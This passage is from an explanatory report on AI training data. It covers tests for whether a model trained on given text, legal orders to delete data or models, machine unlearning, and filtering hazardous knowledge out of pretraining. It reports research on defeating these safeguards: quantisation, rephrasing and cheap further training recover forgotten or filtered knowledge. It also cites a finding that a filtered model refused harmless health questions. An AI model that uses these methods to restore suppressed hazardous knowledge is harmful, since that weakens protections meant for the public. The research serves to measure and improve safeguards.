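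Image models may be easier to test. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) report in *CDI* that an owner with as few as 70 pictures could tell with more than 99% confidence whether an image generator had trained on them.

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid the comparison problem by planting a marker. It generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to hide in its pages, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the pages, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This false positive rate is known because the publisher chose the string at random. Mapmakers have long used invented streets to catch copyists in a similar way.

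Rare strings are hard to detect because they have little effect on a model. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia could reliably detect strings in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, only if the strings occurred at least 90 times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in training data, and detection of the longest ones reached an AUC of 0.75 after 1,000 repetitions. Deduplication would remove many such repeats, and a filter may discard random characters as junk.

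*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a less conspicuous method. The owner uses a machine to write several paraphrases of each text, publishes one and keeps the rest private, then checks whether the model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions. This worked on test collections that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. To use the method, a newspaper would have to publish machine paraphrases of its reporters' articles, which many editors would refuse to do. The test also requires token probabilities, which companies that offer closed models often don't reveal.

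### Evidence in court

American litigants can often obtain the data itself through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In 2024 a federal magistrate judge in California approved a protocol under which authors' lawyers could examine OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on dedicated virtual machines. In November 2024, after the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the erased data but not the folder structure or file names. The publishers told the court they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested.

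Inspecting a company's files can prove that it copied a particular work. The list of works in the *Bartz* settlement came from Anthropic's pirated files and required no testing of Claude. But a plaintiff must sue and convince a judge that the claim is plausible before inspecting such files. The European Commission refers rights holders to a rule that lets courts order an infringer to reveal where its material came from, but that rule also applies only once infringement proceedings are under way.

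A public summary can help a plaintiff reach that stage. If a developer names a public dataset and the bridge report is in it, the newspaper has good evidence that the developer downloaded a copy, even if a filter removed the article before training. This evidence is enough for a claim about copying at collection, but it doesn't establish that the model learned from the article, which matters for claims about the model or its output.

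Membership inference on a single article is too weak for either purpose. American federal judges consider the known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit scientific evidence, and nobody can state this test's error rate with confidence. A planted marker would be much harder to dismiss because its error rate is known, and a long extracted passage would also be much harder to dismiss. Neither shows where the developer got the text, because an aggregator may have copied the article along with its marker.

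Proving that a developer did not use particular data is even harder. Searching an open corpus and finding no match comes close to proof, if the developer trained on that corpus and nothing else. With a closed model, a low membership score is weak evidence that the data was left out, and an inspector sees only the files the company hands over. A developer that left out every site that refused its crawler has no good way to prove it without publishing the data.

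## Removing data or knowledge from a trained model

If an audit finds the resident's home address in the training data, the resident may ask the developer to remove it. The developer could delete the stored text, block the address in the chatbot's answers, make the model behave as if it had never trained on a given page, or make it unable to state the address at all.

Suppose the address appears on five pages: a planning notice, a club newsletter, an old directory and two forum posts. The table shows how the developer can achieve any one of these aims while failing at the others.

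| What the developer does | What it achieves | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes all the text it trained on | It no longer holds the five pages | The model still gives the address to anyone who asks |
| Adds a filter that catches the address | Users of the chatbot don't see it | The pages are still on disk, and the model still produces the address when someone runs it without the filter |
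| Retrains without the newsletter | The new model owes nothing to the newsletter | The stored archive is unchanged, and the new model has learned the address from the other four pages |
| Trains the model further until it can't state the address | The model no longer supplies the address from memory | The pages are still on disk, the extra training has changed the model in other ways, and a chatbot with a search tool can still find the address online |

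### What the law requires a developer to delete

The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some cases, such as when a company has processed their data unlawfully. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether this right covers trained models is still an open question, though computer scientists often assume it does. The answer depends partly on whether a model holds personal data at all, and Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB disagree about that.

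In its July 2026 draft, the EDPB concedes that, with current techniques, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". It therefore relies on output filters for sensitive data for now, but adds that unlearning algorithms might replace filters or retraining if they could one day guarantee deletion. This part of the draft doesn't cover home addresses, which are not sensitive data under the GDPR, but a developer would probably use the same kind of filter for them.

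The resident would have to supply enough information to be identified, because a developer that has no need to identify the people in its data can otherwise refuse an erasure request. The filter also has to detect the address, so the developer must keep a record of what it is hiding. It could store a hash instead of the address itself, but an exact-match hash would miss the same address written differently.

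In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to delete models, first in 2019 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In January 2021 it proposed an order requiring Everalbum, whose photo app had allegedly misled users about facial recognition, to delete the photos it had obtained improperly and the models built from them. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* quotes a commissioner who welcomed the refusal to let the company keep the "fruits" of its conduct. In March 2022, a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms derived from health data that its Kurbo app had collected from children as young as eight, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

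The FTC now seems less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletion as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). On the same day, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid without requiring any deletion. OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, and certified this to the FTC in April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

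Copyright law also allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in *Bartz*, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, and all copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. It may keep its scans of printed books, and it must keep any files that another legal duty requires it to preserve. The agreement doesn't mention destroying models. In it, Anthropic stated that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is correct, destroying those models would not have removed anything learned from the pirated files. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released.

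### Whether destroying a whole model is proportionate

In its opinion of December 2024, the EDPB (2024) states that regulators can order a developer that trained on personal data unlawfully to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and the possibility of retraining the model.

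Destruction is easiest to justify when the unlawful data was the basis of the model. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored whether customers would have enough money for their App Store purchases. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had supplied data without its users' consent, including the data on 16 million people used to build the model (PIPC, 2025). The model would not have existed without that data. The same is roughly true of Everalbum's face recognition. It would also be true of Clearview, so Clearview's objection that deletion could end its business is weak.

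In a general language model, by contrast, unlawfully collected pages may be a tiny share of the training data. Five pages would be one in 630 million of the 3.15 billion web documents in Ai2's mix. Destroying the model because of them would also destroy what it learned from lawful data, and would take far more from the developer than the developer gained from the breach. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* concludes that destroying a model is often an inappropriate remedy. It also distinguishes orders based on unlawful data from orders based on harmful use. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the second kind, since Mintz (2024) describes it as a case about allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

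However, every person's share of a web corpus is tiny. If a regulator judged each complaint separately, the argument from small shares would always rule out destruction, even if most of the corpus were unlawful. A developer could also make any breach look smaller by adding more data. The regulator should therefore consider the whole breach, including the data of people who have not complained.

For a small breach, a cheaper remedy is to require the developer to leave the data out of its next model and to filter the current model's output until the replacement is ready. Developers regularly train new models, and leaving five pages out of a planned training run costs almost nothing. The developer would have to train the new model without starting from the old one. If the developer has published the old model for download, neither this remedy nor an order to destroy the developer's own copy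 will affect the copies that others hold.

### Retraining and separable training

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean only one thing, namely making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of data. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. If *X* is the model after unlearning and *Y* is a model retrained without the data, a common version of the standard requires, for every set *S* of possible models,

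Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

and the same with *X* and *Y* exchanged. Let *S* be the models that state the resident's address when asked. If one in 1,000 retrained models would do so, perhaps by a lucky guess, and ε is 0.1, then at most about 1.1 in 1,000 unlearned models may do so, plus the small allowance δ.

Full retraining meets the standard by definition. Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 model in about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, using at most 1.16 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.3 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 35 times as much computation, which would cost around $80 million at the same price and efficiency. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer an erasure request, extendable by two more, so a developer could not retrain for each person and would have to handle requests in batches.

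Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021, which works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 separate parts called shards, and records where each page goes.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and saves copies along the way.
3. It combines the 20 models' predictions into one answer.
4. When someone asks for a page to be removed, it retrains only the model that saw the page, starting from the last copy saved before the page appeared.

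Removing one page then requires repeating at most a twentieth of the original training. But five pages scattered at random would fall into about 4.5 different shards on average, so removing them could require repeating as much as 23%. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the text. By the 2022 scaling formula, cutting 15 trillion tokens to 0.75 trillion raises a model's loss by about 0.11, roughly seven times the effect of losing 45% of the tokens. Combining the models would recover some of that, but running 20 models makes every answer much more expensive. Developers also have to choose this design before training and, as Bogen and colleagues note, cannot apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3.

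*FlexOlmo* (2025), from researchers at Ai2 and elsewhere, describes a more practical version for language models. Each data owner trains a separate module on its own data, and the developer can add the module to a shared model or leave it out later without retraining. Adding these modules to a model trained on public data improved results by an average of 41%. A newspaper with a large archive could withdraw its module when a licence expired. The method would not help the resident, whose address appears across ordinary web pages used to train the shared model.

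### Approximate unlearning

Most methods for large language models instead change the finished model. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the tokens in the unwanted text less likely. The loss has no upper limit, so the adjustments can continue long after the unwanted information is gone, until the model writes nonsense on every subject.

Developers can stop early or train on other text at the same time to preserve the model's abilities. Negative preference optimisation, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, weakens the push as it succeeds. If *r* is the probability of the unwanted answer divided by its original probability, the method multiplies the gradient ascent step by

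2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start *r* is 1 and the step has full strength. With β at 1, the step falls to about 2% of its strength once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before.

Other methods change the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Further training pushes the representations of text on the unwanted topic towards a random direction, which leaves the later layers with little usable information, while keeping the representations of other text close to their original values. The model then tends to answer questions on the topic incoherently, unlike a model that had never read about it.

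### What the benchmarks found

TOFU was one of three benchmarks from 2024 that shaped the field. Maini, Feng and colleagues wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, trained models on them, and tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were invented, the researchers could easily train a comparison model that had never learned about them. They then used a statistical test to check whether the two models differed in their preferences between right and wrong answers. None of the methods they tried made the models forget effectively. Zhang and colleagues later reported reasonable results even when models had to forget half the authors.

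Passing the TOFU test can mean little when the forget set is small. A forget set covering two authors has only 40 questions, so the test can miss a gap of up to about 30 percentage points between the two distributions. With 400 questions, it can miss a gap of about 10 points. TOFU is also easier than the resident's case because each invented fact comes from a known set of questions rather than from unknown pages in a web crawl.

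MUSE, by Shi, Lee and colleagues, tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced both word-for-word copying and knowledge of the content. But only one avoided severe privacy leakage, where a membership test can still detect that the model was trained on the text. Leakage can result from too much unlearning as well as too little, because a passage to which the model assigns an unusually low probability also stands out. Many methods also made the models worse in general, and the methods handled large removals and successive requests poorly.

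WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues, measures hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B, a small open model, before and after the team changed its representations. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
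| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The one-point loss on MMLU hides larger losses in subjects close to the material being removed. College biology scores stayed fairly stable, but scores on ordinary virology and computer security questions fell sharply. A medical student might notice this more than a person planning harm would. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing for this kind of damage before unlearning begins. Yoon and colleagues add that WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so a low score shows that the model answers badly but doesn't establish that it has lost what it learned.

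Later work has cast doubt on the early successes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, mostly on the MUSE texts. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a routine way to save memory. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found that a simple classifier could use a model's answers to relevant questions to identify, with more than 90% accuracy, whether it had undergone unlearning. If the model behaved as if it had never seen the data, the classifier could not do this.

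Rephrasing or translating a question can also bring back supposedly forgotten answers, and knowledge that seemed to be gone often returns after modest further training. However, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) showed that specially optimised inputs could make a model produce random strings of more than 400 characters that had never been in its training data. If an auditor recovers the resident's address with such a powerful method, the address may have come from the auditor's input rather than the model's training. A fair test applies the same method to a model that never learned the address and compares the results.

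More durable removal is possible but takes more computation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed a skill by ordinary unlearning, then added noise to a copy of the model and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and needed 60% to 80% as much computation. The experiments used small models learning artificial tasks. If the figures held for full-size models, a developer would save at most 40% of the computation needed to retrain.

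### Whether suppression is enough

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 experts in machine learning, law and policy, think that policymakers expect too much of unlearning. Their argument has five parts:

1. Suppressing an output leaves the information in the model.
2. Removing training data does not reliably prevent the output. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons pictures, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had taken photographs of him at places like Disney World.
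3. A model can produce what it never stored. If a user describes the resident, the model may infer an illness from what it learned about similar people.
4. Controlling what a model writes does not control what people do with it. A harmless detail about one chemical reaction might be the piece that a dangerous user lacked.
5. Both removal and suppression can damage knowledge that nobody meant to touch.

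They conclude that no technical method will produce a model that can do "everything but X". The fourth point applies to any safeguard that works on the model, not just unlearning. The second and third are more damaging because they apply even to full retraining, which researchers treat as the ideal.

One reply is that the law often requires less than removal. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage. A regulator could treat a chatbot similarly and test how hard it is to extract a person's address after the developer has tried to suppress it. Bogen and colleagues accept much of this, writing that suppression is often what people care about and that reasonable efforts may satisfy some laws even if the results are imperfect. The EDPB's current reliance on filters also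 supports this view.

In the resident's case, this reply is fairly convincing as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, because the harm is that strangers can learn the address, and a good filter prevents most of that. The reply fails where the law forbids storage itself, as in the Munich ruling on song lyrics.

Suppression is also the wrong remedy when the complaint is about the training itself. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission, then makes it fail on the original problems. The model can still solve similar problems, so the developer keeps the benefit of the training. Likewise, if a newspaper objects to unpaid training, blocking quotations from its articles still leaves the developer with the benefit.

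With hazardous knowledge, the concern is users who will try to get around a safeguard. A method that stops a model from answering casual questions may be good enough for song lyrics but offer little protection against someone who can retrain an open model. Developers therefore have a reason to filter hazardous material out before training, if the model cannot learn the same things from the remaining data.

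## Whether leaving data out keeps knowledge out

Before filtering a corpus, a developer has to decide which knowledge to keep out of the model. This might include facts about private people, such as a home address; protected expression, such as a reporter's sentences; and knowledge that would help someone do serious harm, such as how to make a biological weapon.

The law on data collection mostly sorts text by the people it identifies or by its owner, while safety filters select text by subject. The resident's dialysis is health data, which the GDPR protects strictly, but it would not help anyone build a weapon. A paper on how a flu virus adapts to spread between mammals may name no patients and carry an open licence. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics from public research archives,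 including Europe PMC and a repository of the US Department of Energy, for its experiments.

### Filtering by subject before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous biology from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and the stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

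The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, which stand in for dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. On the multiple-choice test they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but safeguards added after training lowered the scores further. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge.

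The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training on the unwanted subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of it. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

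305 million tokens is only about one 1,800th of what the models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats a training run of that size as enough to undo the filtering, and estimates that it would cost about $50 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset may be the real obstacle, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

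Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, when they filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of its margin over guessing, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. This is weak evidence about stronger models, because a model that starts at 33.7% has little hazardous knowledge to lose. The researchers did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

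They also compared filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on AI-written test documents, but when they added it as a second check on a cheaper classifier's decisions, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on everything. A filter's accuracy on artificial examples may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works on real web pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors, cost and damage to dataset quality among the main difficulties.

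Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

### Larger models and longer-lasting filters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for weapons, because the models they had the resources to train know too little about weapons for a test to detect a change. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical tokens and kept the surrounding text. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they discarded whole documents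 instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts specific to a subject, which filtering removes from the training data.

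Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. When viral proteins were filtered out, moving from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about them only 36% as much as it did without the filter, compared with 99% for other proteins. But further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance for no more than $79 in computing time for the largest model, so the filter would stop only people who lack the data or the skill to do this.

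A developer can make filtering harder to undo by also training the model against the unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and interleaved ordinary pretraining with gradient ascent, which makes unwanted text less likely. To match an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as with filtering alone.

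### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters miss some relevant documents and flag some irrelevant ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. Their alternative keeps the hazardous text in training and controls which parameters it can change.

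In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter. In this method, the developer reserves a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject. The training program updates only that group on text labelled as hazardous, and switches the group off on text labelled as safe so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Hazardous text that nobody labelled still tends to change mostly the reserved group, which already handles that subject. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

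*Gradient Routing* (2024) described an early version, which used 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to pick out virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same general performance, their method removed more biology than filtering did, though it slowed general learning by 6%. The removal was about as durable as filtering, since restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after unlearning.

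Roland and colleagues extended the idea by using a separate module for each subject. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the model. This approach needs one training run, while filtering would need five to produce the same set of models.

They also tested what happens when half the labels are missing. With its modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The modules clearly helped, but both models still knew a lot about the removed subjects. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used, and they did not test whether the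 separation survives instruction training.

### Knowledge from the prompt

A model can also use hazardous knowledge from its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper. A safeguard added after training made models fail even when the prompt included the abstract, so combining it with filtering protects against more kinds of attack. None of the combinations worked when the researchers both trained the model further on the subject and supplied the abstract.

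O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right page with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when the person needs only a single abstract, but less so when a model can find dozens of papers and explain to a novice how they fit together.

### Inferring what no document states

Even a perfect filter removes only text that states or discusses the unwanted knowledge. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a missing fact from scattered hints. They gave five large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and further trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about their distance and direction from other cities. No single statement reveals which city it is. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and a few more fix its location.

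The trained models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also choose the typical food of a country that the training statements never mentioned. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been trained on them, it essentially failed, so the trained models had probably combined the hints during training. In another test, models inferred from individual tosses how often a coin landed heads.

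GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about invented chatbots to infer which one had produced a given answer, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this. Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained only to make risky choices then described themselves as risky.

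These experiments make inference easier than it would be in pretraining, because they supply thousands of hints about a few hidden facts. In a web crawl, there might be only a few hints among billions of irrelevant pages. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. They also cautioned that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in ways other than size.

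The kind of knowledge matters too. A model might work out part of a laboratory method from general biology, because the method follows from how cells and viruses behave. It can't work out the resident's house number unless its training text contains clues about the resident, and it is very unlikely to produce the reporter's exact sentences by chance.

So larger models may lose more from filtering and also be better at filling the gaps. The two findings are compatible because the filtering experiments only go up to about 7 billion parameters and mostly measure how well a model predicts text or recalls facts. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could again become less useful for very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few missed documents or from examples found by search. They would still filter, because a model that must reason its way to an answer gives a monitoring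 system more text to check.

### Whether limits on scraping make models safer

It would be convenient if the legal limits on scraping also kept dangerous or private knowledge out of models. For that to be true, three things have to hold:

1. The limits remove the sources of that knowledge from the training data.
2. The knowledge disappears along with those sources.
3. The model can't get it back.

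For hazardous knowledge, the first premise is mostly false. Much of the relevant science is in open archives whose owners want people to read and reuse the material. To restore medical knowledge to their filtered models, Rathi and Radford used papers from the Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed text. A developer that followed the strictest copyright standard would still have had those papers.

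The first premise is more plausible for private people, since data protection law is about them. A developer that follows the EDPB's advice will exclude some kinds of site and remove identifying details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of the model's pretraining data. An opt-out by one site does much less, since the other pages with the resident's address stay in the corpus.

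Whether the second premise holds depends on how the developer chooses what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 8% of their documents by subject, and their models lost nearly all measurable knowledge of that subject. When Fan and colleagues removed 8% of their tokens by following robots.txt, most test scores hardly changed. The two experiments used different models and tests, but one would expect this contrast, because a subject filter removes every account of a fact that it can find, while an opt-out removes one owner's account and leaves any republished copies.

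The third premise holds best for the reporter's sentences, because a model is unlikely to produce them on its own. It can still copy them from a page it retrieves, and it can find private facts through search too. If someone publishes the model's parameters, further training can also give it hazardous knowledge.

Limits on scraping can therefore protect a private fact that appears on only a few pages, if all of those pages are excluded. They do little to keep out weapons knowledge, which a developer has to filter by subject, regardless of who legally owns the text. Copyright risks also encourage developers to keep their training data secret, as Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025). That secrecy makes the filter hard to check. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biology from an open model's training data, but outsiders can't inspect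 that data to see how well the filter worked.

### When the reliable sources leave

Excluding text based on who owns it could also make models less safe. Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. When Fan and colleagues left out sites that refuse crawlers, the clearest loss was in medicine.

Without medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave many incoherent answers to common health questions, but some of their answers were fluent and false. One model linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease, an answer a user could easily mistake for advice.

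However, Rathi and Radford removed the whole subject of medicine, from good and bad sources alike, whereas opt-outs remove only some sources. A developer may lose WebMD and Healthline but keep openly licensed research papers and forums where people recommend home remedies. A model trained on that mixture would probably know a fair amount of medicine, but it would have fewer examples of careful advice in plain language. None of these experiments tested such a mixture, so the size of the danger is unknown.

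Refusal training offers a partial remedy. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline health questions. The model trained with medical tokens hidden learned this better than an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. The model trained without whole medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Refusal makes sense for questions about weapons, but it would not help someone asking about dry lips. For health and news, a developer would do better to license reliable pages or give the remaining reliable ones more weight in training.
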